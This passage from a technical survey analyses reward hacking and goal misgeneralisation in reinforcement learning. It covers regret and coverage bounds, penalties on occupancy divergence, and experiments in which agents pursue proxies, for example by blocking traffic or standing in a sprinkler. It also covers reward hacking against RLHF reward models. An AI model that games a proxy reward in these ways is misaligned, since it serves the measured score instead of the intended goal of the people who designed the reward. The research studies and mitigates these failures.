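The closest published result to the regret bound concerns reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a reward function that the designer wrote or learned from data, but poorly on the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call R' an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising R' and getting a policy with a lower true return than the base policy's.

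The definition allows R and R' to differ by any amount where the base policy never visits. Scale and constant offsets don't matter either, so R + 0.1 and 2R both have a correlation of 1 with R. Rewards learned from data fit the definition if they are accurate. If the mean squared difference between R and R' is at most 10 per cent of the variance of R, the correlation is at least 0.9.

Let D be the base policy's occupancy. Let G be the amount by which a new policy π raises the average reward under R, in standard deviations of R under D, and let G' be the same quantity for R'. If π visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits, the theorem is

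G ≥ ( G' − √( (1 − r²) × χ²(d^π, D) ) ) / r

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under D, and call them Z and Z'. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, Z' − rZ, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² on the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under d^π is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That average equals G' − rG, and rearranging gives the result.

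Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward rises by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the bound is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

One plus the chi-squared divergence is the second moment of the density ratio, so this is a coverage bound for the policy that the proxy recommends. It has no term for the coverage of the best policy because it compares the new policy with the base policy, whose coefficient is 1. The guarantee is therefore weaker, since a policy can beat the base policy and still be far from the best one.

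The bound can also be too weak to show that a policy improves the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every r between 0 and 1. In their construction for r = 0.5, two thirds of episodes start in a state where the agent chooses x or y, and the rest start in a state where the choice makes no difference. The true reward R is 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 in the other state. The proxy reward R' is 1, 0 and −1, respectively. The base policy chooses x or y with equal probability. Always choosing x improves both rewards and raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.60.

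### Penalising actions or occupancies

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence between occupancies. Language models are usually trained with a penalty on changes in action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, in general, no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

In their counterexample, the agent can stay in a good state or move permanently to a bad one, and the bad state scores higher on the proxy. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the base policy moves with probability 0.01 at each step. Raising that probability to 0.02 hardly changes the action distribution, but it raises the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states from one half to about two thirds. Whatever form the penalty takes, the apparent gain exceeds it if the horizon is long enough.

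They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is a high average speed. An agent that optimises only the proxy stops a car on the slip road, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely but leaves the cars behind the stopped car waiting indefinitely. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin than on the patient's health. The proxy in a pandemic simulator leaves out the political downsides of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

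The fifth environment uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a language model to score well on it. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. The action penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. It therefore penalises very large ratios much less than the chi-squared divergence does.

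| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
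| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. With the occupancy penalty, the agent closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic one. Penalising state occupancy alone was less reliable, and in traffic it gave −2.18, worse than either action penalty.

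For the language model, each answer counts as a single action, so action and occupancy penalties are the same and the only comparison is between KL and chi-squared. Another language model rated the chi-squared version's answers better than the base model's 52.8 per cent of the time in the median run, compared with 51.5 per cent for the KL version. The gap was much larger in the worst of the five runs, with 52.0 per cent for chi-squared and 11.9 per cent for KL.

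Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem needs the density ratio to limit how far the agent strays from the base policy, because the proxy is known to agree with the true reward only where that policy goes. The data therefore lack coverage of the true reward, even though the agent can explore the dynamics freely. However, Laidlaw and colleagues call their setting and offline reinforcement learning "fundamentally different", arguing that offline learning suffers from a lack of coverage while their difficulty is a misspecified reward.

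### Preparing for every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply pessimism to this problem. Their agent maximises its return under the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They solve the inner minimisation exactly, which gives

G ≥ r G' − √(1 − r²) × √( χ²(d^π, D) − G'² )

We can derive this by splitting the rescaled true reward into rZ' and a remainder that is uncorrelated with Z'. Even in the worst case, the remainder can lower the true gain only through the part of the density ratio that is uncorrelated with the proxy, so G'² is subtracted from the divergence. In the example with r = 0.8, G' = 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.375 to 0.41.

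They also restrict the plausible rewards to weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. The table shows results for traffic, on a scale where the base policy scores 0. "Known features" are those in the proxy. "True features" are those in the true reward, including one that the agent did not see in training.

| Method | True reward | Worst correlated reward | Worst with known features | Worst with true features |
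|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.91 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Worst case over all rewards | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Worst case over linear rewards | 16.46 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

Allowing every correlated reward makes the worst case so severe that it is of little use. No method had a better worst case than the base policy in any of the five environments, although most of the trained policies did better than it under the true reward. With the known features, only the linear method had a positive worst case, both in traffic and in the pandemic environment (0.65). This shows the benefit of counting only plausible differences, but doing so is risky, because both figures became negative (−0.12 and −0.17) when the evaluation used the true features.

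Preparing for the worst case often reduced the true reward. The method that considers all rewards earned less true reward than the chi-squared penalty in traffic, tomatoes and the language model, and more in the other two environments. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of their penalty, which a designer could not do in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng's own method depends on r, which is also unknown, and they chose the value with the best worst-case return.

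Training does not always find the best policy for the chosen r. In the traffic experiment, an agent trained for r = 0.3 had a worst case of −22 when evaluated at r = 0.9. An agent trained for r = 0.9 should have done at least as well there, but its worst case was −9,330.

These worst cases also leave out states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the correlation places no limit on the true reward. In traffic, the agent with the chi-squared penalty spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in these states and actions. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute this to poor estimates of the density ratio, and training the estimator for longer halved the figure. Their own two methods reduced it to zero. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the estimator detected none for any agent, but Liu, Sun and Zheng caution that it may have missed some.

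## How is coverage measured over environments instead of states and actions?

The bounds so far compare a policy's visits with data from a single environment. But agents that must handle new situations usually train on many environments, and the corner-seeking mouse causes harm in mazes that were rare or absent in training. We can measure coverage of mazes with the same density ratio by treating the maze as part of the state.

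### Two factors in the density ratio

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a family of levels that share a reward function but differ in their starting states and transition probabilities. Let p(θ) be the probability of level θ in training and q(θ) its probability in deployment. Within a level, write d_θ^π for the policy's occupancy and D_θ for the distribution of the data. The density ratio over levels, states and actions is then

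[q(θ) × d_θ^π(s, a)] / [p(θ) × D_θ(s, a)] = [q(θ) / p(θ)] × [d_θ^π(s, a) / D_θ(s, a)]

The first factor depends on which levels training includes and how often, and the second on how well the data cover each level. Coverage is poor if a designer generates endless mazes but records only the first room of each. It is also poor if the designer records every square of three mazes and then deploys the mouse in a fourth.

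Suppose large mazes make up 5 per cent of training and 50 per cent of deployment, a ratio of 10. Small mazes fall from 95 to 50 per cent, a ratio of about 0.5. If the ratio within a level reaches 2 in large mazes and 20 in small ones, the two ratios multiply to 20 in large mazes and about 10 in small ones. The overall coefficient is the larger product, 20. The two largest ratios, 10 and 20, are not multiplied together because they occur in different mazes. Good exploration therefore matters most in levels that are more common in deployment than in training.

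*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between adding trajectories in a fixed environment, adding objectives under fixed rules, and adding environments with new rules. More trajectories can improve only the second factor, and only if they include new states or actions.

### From training regret to deployment regret

If an agent trains by interaction and its policy then stays fixed, it visits the same states and actions in a given level before and after deployment. The second factor is then 1, and only the level coefficient remains:

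C_L = max over θ of q(θ) / p(θ)

Let G(θ) be the policy's regret in level θ. Suppose that the policy observes the level, as a mouse does if it can see the whole maze. One policy can then be optimal in every level at once, so the regret over a mixture of levels is the average of G. Since G(θ) is never negative,

deployment regret = Σ p(θ) × [q(θ) / p(θ)] × G(θ) ≤ C_L × training regret

This is the same inequality that bounded Bellman errors under the policy's distribution by those under the data distribution, applied here to regret. It does not involve a proxy objective, so it holds whatever the agent is pursuing.

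Suppose that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy gives a poor return, and that deployment contains only such levels. If their relative frequencies stay the same, each is 1/α times as common in deployment as in training, so C_L = 1/α. If their relative frequencies change, C_L is larger.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops at a regret of 0.02. With α = 0.1, the bound on deployment regret is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. With α = 0.01, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Even the bound of 0.2 is consistent with a mouse that ignores the cheese in a fifth of the distinguishing mazes, or with a proxy that lowers the return by 0.2 in each of them.

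The bound is exact when all the training regret comes from distinguishing levels. In the earlier example, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 maze out of 100. A corner-seeking mouse that gets nothing in that maze has a training regret of 0.01 and a deployment regret of 1, which is exactly 100 times as much. The bound based on differences between reward functions was twice as large because it uses coefficients for two policies.

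Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a complementary result for the case where α is no larger than the regret ε that training tolerates. Some policy then meets the training standard but is still optimal for the proxy in deployment, where it performs substantially worse than optimal under the intended objective. Together, the two results show that for a proxy that earns nothing in distinguishing levels, such a policy can meet the training standard if and only if α ≤ ε. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and how often training finds one is an empirical question.

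A designer who does not know the deployment distribution q has to allow for a deployment that consists of a single level. With N possible levels, at least one has a training probability of 1/N or less, so the worst-case coefficient is at least N for any training distribution p. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the ratio of q to p by letting an adversary choose the training levels in which the current policy has the most regret. If a policy's regret stays below ε against this adversary, it stays below ε for every q. That guarantee depends on the adversary finding the distinguishing levels and on the reward being correct in them.

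### When the policy cannot see the level

The proof fails if the policy does not observe the level. Suppose a mouse must choose left or right in the dark, and the cheese is on the left in 99 of 100 training levels but always on the right in deployment. No policy does better in training than always going left, so the shortfall against the best available policy is zero. In deployment the shortfall is 1, although the level coefficient is only 100. The proof fails because a policy can do better in some levels than the best policy for the training mix, so its regret in those levels is negative.

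Abdel Sadek and colleagues restore the relationship by comparing the policy with the best available policy in each level separately. Training regret then also includes the lowest average regret that any single policy can achieve. For the mouse in the dark, this is 0.01, so the bound becomes 100 × 0.01 = 1. This bound is correct but useless, and further training cannot reduce it.

### When training uses a finite list of levels

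Designers often train on a fixed list of levels from a generator. Any level not on the list has a training probability of zero, so a single new level in deployment makes the level coefficient infinite, even if that level comes from the same generator. Taken literally, an infinite coefficient would rule out any guarantee for new levels.

The argument for the photograph classifier supplies a better one, with levels in place of photographs. If a generator draws n levels independently and training picks one policy out of N, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's average regret over everything the generator can produce exceeds its regret on the list by at most

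√( log(2N/δ) / (2n) )

For a million policies and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 0.21 for 200 levels, 0.03 for 10,000 and 0.009 for 100,000. More steps in the same levels do not reduce it. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so these figures show a trend but do not predict the network's performance.

The level coefficient still matters if deployment differs from the generator, but it now compares those two distributions and ignores the list:

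deployment regret ≤ C_L × (regret on the list + margin)

With α = 0.1, 10,000 levels and a regret of 0.02 on the list, the bound rises from 0.2 to about 0.5.

A short list may also contain no distinguishing levels. If the generator produces them 1 per cent of the time, a list of 200 independent draws has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none. A corner-seeking mouse would then have no regret on the list, and further training on those levels could not correct its behaviour.

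In offline learning, both factors of the density ratio return. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, draw n environments at random and record K trajectories in each. Their algorithm computes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate policy's return in each environment separately, and picks the policy with the highest average. With high probability, its shortfall is at most

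7 √( 2 log(6N/δ) / n ) + (2/n) Σ_i Σ_h E_{i,π*}[ Γ_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) ]

In this formula, N is the size of the policy class, π* is the single policy that performs best on average across environments, and Γ_{i,h} is the uncertainty that remains in environment i at step h about the states and actions π* visits. The first term falls only with more environments, not with more data from each one. It is about 0.43 when N is one million, the confidence level is 95 per cent and there are 10,000 environments. The second term measures coverage within environments. It shrinks like 1/√K if the data cover each environment thoroughly and the problem is linear in known features.

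The second term averages over environments, so a few poorly explored ones have little effect. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts a single policy on each environment in turn, then returns one of the intermediate policies at random. For this algorithm, the first term depends on the number of actions and the length of an episode instead of the size of the policy class.

Both guarantees assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. We cannot account for a change in that distribution just by multiplying the guarantees by a level coefficient, because the policies do not observe which environment they are in, so the problem from the example of the mouse in the dark applies.

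A lower bound confirms that more data per environment cannot make up for too few environments. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources*, consider a target task that the learner never sees. Each data source is a randomly altered version of the task, such as the records of one hospital, and the alterations average out to zero. Let L† be the smallest number of sources that cover any state and action the optimal policy visits. To come within ε of the optimal return over H steps, the learner needs both

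L† K ≳ C† H² S / ε² and L† ≳ H² / ε²

where K is the number of trajectories per source, S is the number of states and C† measures how well the sources cover the optimal policy together. If either condition fails, there are two possible targets such that any algorithm misses the required accuracy on at least one of them with a probability of at least 1/8.

The second condition does not involve K. Even if the learner knows every source perfectly, averaging L† random alterations leaves an error of order 1/√L† per step, which can add up to H/√L† over an episode. For 10 steps and an accuracy of 1, the learner needs on the order of 100 sources, and four times as many for an accuracy of 0.5. Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets both conditions up to a power of H. No single source has to cover all of the optimal policy, as long as enough sources cover each part of it.

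### Merging data without labels

Wang and colleagues show what can happen when a learner pools the records without knowing which environment each came from. Their example has one decision, three actions and two equally likely environments:

| | Upper action | Middle action | Lower action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first environment | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward in the second environment | −1 | 1 | 1 |
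| Environment in which the data record it | first | first, rarely | second |

In the merged data, the upper and lower actions always have a reward of 1 and the middle action always has a reward of 0. A learner that treats these rewards as accurate picks the upper or lower action and gets an average reward of 0 over the two environments, while the middle action would get 0.5. More data from the same sources would not improve the learner's choice.

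A density ratio computed on the merged data does not detect the problem. The upper and lower actions each make up about half of the records, so the coefficient is about 2 for a policy that always chooses one of them. Once the ratio includes the environment, it is infinite for every policy, because each action is missing from the records of at least one environment. Environment labels would reveal this gap, but the data would still lack the middle action's reward in the second environment.

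Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, merged data look as if they came from one average environment. Its transitions at each state and action are an average of the individual environments' transitions, weighted by how often each environment's data contain that state and action. Jia and colleagues used the same kind of averaging in their lower bound, but over states instead of environments.

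One label can cover several environments. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a learner that groups similar sources into clusters. Larger clusters provide more data for each estimate but introduce errors where the sources in a cluster differ. The paper applies the method to health records of treatment decisions for multiple sclerosis.

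### When nearby environments behave alike

A density ratio treats two levels as unrelated even if they are almost the same. If a small change to an environment has only a small effect on returns, distance can take the ratio's place. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for teams of agents that train on several tasks:

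regret in a new task ≤ ε + 2L × (distance to the nearest training task)

Here ε is the largest regret in any training task, and L limits how fast any policy's return can change with the distance between tasks. The proof starts with the best policy for the new task. Running it in the nearest training task instead changes its return by at most L times the distance. In that training task, the trained policy is at most ε worse than this policy. Moving the trained policy to the new task changes its return by at most L times the distance again.

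Suppose a robot's tasks differ only in how slippery the floor is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L = 0.2. With one training task in the middle of the scale, the second term can reach 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Five evenly spaced tasks reduce that maximum to 0.04. But if tasks differ in ten such ways, a grid with five values for each needs almost 10 million tasks.

The bound contains no frequencies, but ε has to hold in every training task, whereas training usually controls an average. Including a distinguishing level only once may therefore not be enough. If one of 200 mazes is distinguishing, a mouse that fails completely in that maze and succeeds perfectly in the rest has an average regret of only 0.005, but ε is 1.

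The smoothness assumption also fits mazes poorly. The distance that Hidaoui and colleagues suggest uses the largest difference in rewards and transitions over all states and actions, so moving one wall can count as much as moving them all. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail when tasks change abruptly, and a proxy objective can produce such a change. For example, moving the cheese one square out of the corner barely alters the maze, but it can reduce the corner-seeking mouse's return from 1 to 0.

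Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume more structure and train in a single environment. Their learner has access to the derivatives of the rewards and transitions with respect to a physical parameter such as friction, and uses them to produce artificial records for nearby values of the parameter. For a fixed policy, the bound on the resulting error in the value function grows with the square of the distance from the training environment.

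Symmetry can link environments that are far apart. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies a robot arm that trains with its shoulder in four positions around a circle and has to reach the centre from any position. Rotating the scene should not change the value of an action. The paper proves that a very wide neural network can generalise perfectly from values that are far too pessimistic, provided that the pessimism is the same in all four positions and the best action still has a clearly higher value than the others. Mild pessimism that differs between positions can lead to much worse generalisation.

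Offline learners estimate values more pessimistically where data are scarce. If one position has plenty of data and another has little, the network may learn different values for them when the values should be equal, and carry that difference over to new positions. The two factors of the density ratio do not capture this effect, which depends on how evenly the data cover the levels.

### More environments or more data from each?

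Early experiments with agents that collect their own data showed that training may require many levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels, each for 200 million steps. They badly overfitted small sets of levels, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

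In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) used the same games to vary the number of levels and the amount of data separately. When they kept the dataset at 1 million recorded steps and increased the number of levels from 200 to 100,000, returns on new levels rose for every offline method, while returns on the training levels hardly changed. When they kept 200 levels and increased the data from 1 million to 10 million steps, returns rose only slightly on both new and training levels, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

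With 100,000 levels, the dataset averages only 10 steps per level, compared with 5,000 for 200 levels. The network therefore generalised best when coverage within each level was minimal. This makes sense only if the network applies what it learns in one level to others. A ratio that treats each level as separate cannot represent that transfer. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiment is evidence about the margin for a finite list, not about the level coefficient.

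The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of adding levels, because for each number of levels, Mediratta and colleagues trained a new expert on that many levels to produce the data. The larger datasets therefore come from different experts as well as more levels.

Copying the expert did better on new levels than offline reinforcement learning, even when half of the data came from a weaker player. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing labels may explain this, because an imitator does not estimate values from the merged data. Their example gives this explanation only limited support, since copying the records in it would also earn about 0.

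Hidaoui and colleagues later ran a similar test in four simulated settings, including a warehouse with several robots. Compared with training on one task, training on 5 to 10 tasks multiplied performance on new tasks by 1.3 to 5.4, averaged over three algorithms. Each extra task brought its own data, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more data. But in the warehouse, adding data for a fixed set of tasks improved performance on those tasks while performance on new ones levelled off. Unlike Mediratta and colleagues, they found that offline reinforcement learning generally outperformed imitation learning.

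Language models show a similar pattern in some tests. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 20,000 problems of one kind, writing a program from examples, with training on 5,000 of those and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's input, predicting its output, and finding an input that makes it fail a test. The mixture gave better results on mathematics, which was in neither training set. On programming, it gave slightly worse results when the model had one attempt and better results when it had ten. In *Agent-World* (2026), a language model's average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978.

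Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found no such steady improvement for models that act on images. As they increased the number of environment types up to 200 with a fixed computing budget, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a mixture of environments scored 43.2 on average, compared with 48.4 for models trained on one environment each. When they replaced the images with text descriptions, the drop was much smaller, from 70.4 to 69.5.

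Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicts in training, where an update that helps in one environment hurts in another. The transfer bound accounts for these conflicts because it multiplies the level coefficient by the training regret. If adding new kinds of environment halves the coefficient but doubles the regret, the bound does not change.

Their remedy measures variety by the abilities an environment requires. They used a language model to break recorded attempts into 72 core abilities, such as locating a target. They then added environments one at a time, favouring those that required new abilities and penalising those that duplicated or conflicted with earlier choices. Thirty environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on them could outperform training on all 200.

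## Does the coefficient predict when trained agents pursue the wrong goal?

The transfer bound limits how much regret a trained policy can have in deployment, but many policies satisfy the bound, and it doesn't determine which of them training will produce. Several experiments varied the share of training levels that separate the intended objective from a proxy. In most of these experiments, deployment contains only levels of that kind, so the level coefficient is one divided by that share.

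### The first experiments

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, rewards an agent for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The level coefficient for this setup is infinite. The agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, though they missed it less often than if they had been unable to see it, so the coin still had some influence. Randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels lowers the coefficient to about 50, and it made the failure much rarer. More randomisation reduced the failure further.

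In another experiment, the cheese was at a random point within a region around the upper right corner of a maze, and the size of the region varied. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, although they relied partly on location until the region was quite large. The coefficient does not reflect this improvement. It is infinite for every region smaller than the maze, because deployment includes cheese positions that never occur in training.

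Shah and colleagues studied a grid world where an agent earns a reward for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, and the agent trained on 25-step episodes kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

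The level coefficient does not measure this problem. If a level is a starting layout, training and deployment use the same levels, so the coefficient is 1. Coverage differs within each level, because states without monsters are rare in the first 25 steps and common later. The transfer bound omits within-level coverage because it assumes the agent visits the same states before and after deployment, which does not hold when episodes are longer.

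Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. The coefficient is infinite for expressions with zero, one or three unknowns, because the prompt included no examples of them. The model handled one and three unknowns correctly, but with none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" An infinite coefficient therefore means that a model could fail, but it doesn't predict which cases the model will fail on.

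### Varying the share of distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of diversity more systematically, in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through randomly generated mazes:

| World | Intended objective | Proxy objective | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
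| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, using one key for each | collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

One generator produced the ordinary levels and another the distinguishing ones. The second generator is imperfect and occasionally puts the cheese in the corner or behind walls, for example. The share of training levels from the second generator, α, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 included for comparison. Deployment used only the second generator, so α values from 0.00001 to 0.1 correspond to level coefficients from 100,000 down to 10.

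The standard training method, domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed mixture throughout training. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained this way pursued the proxy unless α was at least about 10 per cent. In Cheese on a Dish, an α of 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The failing agents still earned high returns on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so they had learned to navigate, but to the wrong goal.

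The table puts these results on a common scale with those for CoinRun:

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels | Level coefficient | Objective pursued in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0 | infinite | mostly the proxy |
| CoinRun | 2% | 50 | mostly the intended one |
| Cheese in the Corner | 1% | 100 | proxy |
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | 10 | intended |
| Keys and Chests | 1% | 100 | proxy |
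| Keys and Chests | 10% | 10 | intended |
| Cheese on a Dish | 0.1% | 1,000 | proxy, unless training is much longer |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 100 | intended |

Within each task, a lower coefficient goes with better generalisation, as we would expect from the transfer bound. But no single threshold works for all the tasks. A coefficient of 100 was low enough in Cheese on a Dish but too high in the other two grid worlds, even though the networks and training algorithm were nearly the same. A designer who relied on the dish experiment to choose the number of distinguishing levels for the next project would have trained a mouse that seeks the corner.

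### When is the failure possible?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem on when training can produce such an agent also covers deployments that mix ordinary and distinguishing levels. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let β > α be the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. Each distinguishing level has a policy that is optimal for the proxy but falls short of the best intended return by more than ℓ. (They write C for ℓ, but here C stands for coefficients.) If α ≤ ε and training accepts any policy with regret at most ε, then it may accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and has regret above βℓ there.

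To prove this, take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than ℓ in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in ordinary levels, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended objective. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its training regret is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than ℓ in a share β of the levels, so its regret exceeds βℓ.

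The comparison with the transfer bound extends to proxies that still earn something in distinguishing levels. If the relative frequencies within each kind of level are the same in training and deployment, the level coefficient is β/α. A policy with a training regret of at most αℓ then has a deployment regret of at most βℓ. A failure of the size in the theorem is therefore impossible if the tolerance ε is at most αℓ and possible if ε is at least α. For α = 0.01 and ℓ = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.005 and 0.01. Between them, whether the failure is possible depends on how much the policies that pursue the proxy lose.

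In practice, we can estimate ε only after training, from the thresholds. A corner-seeking mouse that never gets the cheese in distinguishing levels has a training regret of about α. Domain randomization produced corner-seeking mice at α = 0.01 but not at 0.1, which suggests that ε was between about 0.01 and 0.1. In Cheese on a Dish, both bounds are ten times smaller. The theorem is consistent with both thresholds, but we could not have used it to predict either.

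Longer training should reduce the tolerance, and an experiment in Cheese on a Dish supports this. At α = 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seeking mice when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. For smaller values of α, further training helped less, and domain randomization still produced dish-seeking mice after 1,500 million steps.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

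The theorem applies to training on a fixed mixture, where a policy can do well overall despite failing in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem covers training against the adversary described earlier, which picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret. If a policy's regret against that adversary is at most ε, its regret is also at most ε under any deployment distribution over the same levels, whatever α is.

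To reach that standard, training has to come within ε of the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. If the policy can see the level, this minimum is zero, because some policy is optimal in every level. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the optimum under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary comes only within η of the worst case, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

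The guarantee is also weaker when the policy cannot see the level. For the mouse in the dark, going left half the time gives a regret of 0.5 whichever side the cheese is on, and no other policy has a better worst case. If the cheese is always on the right in deployment, going right would have no regret, but the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most ε + 0.5.

An adversary that minimises the agent's return, instead of maximising its regret, tends to produce mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agent can learn nothing from those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixtures about 80 per cent of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) gives as an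 advantage of scoring levels by regret that it avoids this problem, because regret is zero where no policy can succeed.

### How regret-based training works in practice

Training methods that approximate this adversary belong to unsupervised environment design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. One, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the training mixture, estimates the current policy's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates.

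The other method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training and may add the edited versions to the buffer. An edit might add a wall or move the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys, so they could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not create the first one.

Both methods need the best possible return in a level to estimate regret. For this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used either the highest return the agent had achieved in that level or the exact value, which they could compute because the mazes are small enough to solve with a graph algorithm.

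In most cases, distinguishing levels made up a much larger share of the buffer than of the original mixture. In Cheese in the Corner at α = 0.01, all the regret-based methods produced mice that sought the cheese, while domain randomization failed to. ACCEL with the exact best return was robust in all three worlds at every positive α tested, including 0.00001. In Cheese on a Dish at the lowest values of α, most regret-based methods performed better after 200 million training steps than domain randomization did after 1,500 million, although regret-based runs took about twice as long per step.

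These results are consistent with the transfer bound, because the coefficient should compare deployment with the levels the agent actually trained on. If the generator produces distinguishing levels 0.1 per cent of the time but they make up 20 per cent of the levels the adversary selects, the coefficient falls from 1,000 to 5. The coefficient also changes during training, because a level loses priority once the agent has learned to solve it.

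Agents can perform well on average and still fail in particular situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each available position. The more advanced methods succeeded in more positions, but some agents still failed to get the cheese in some of them.

### When the adversary misses the levels that matter

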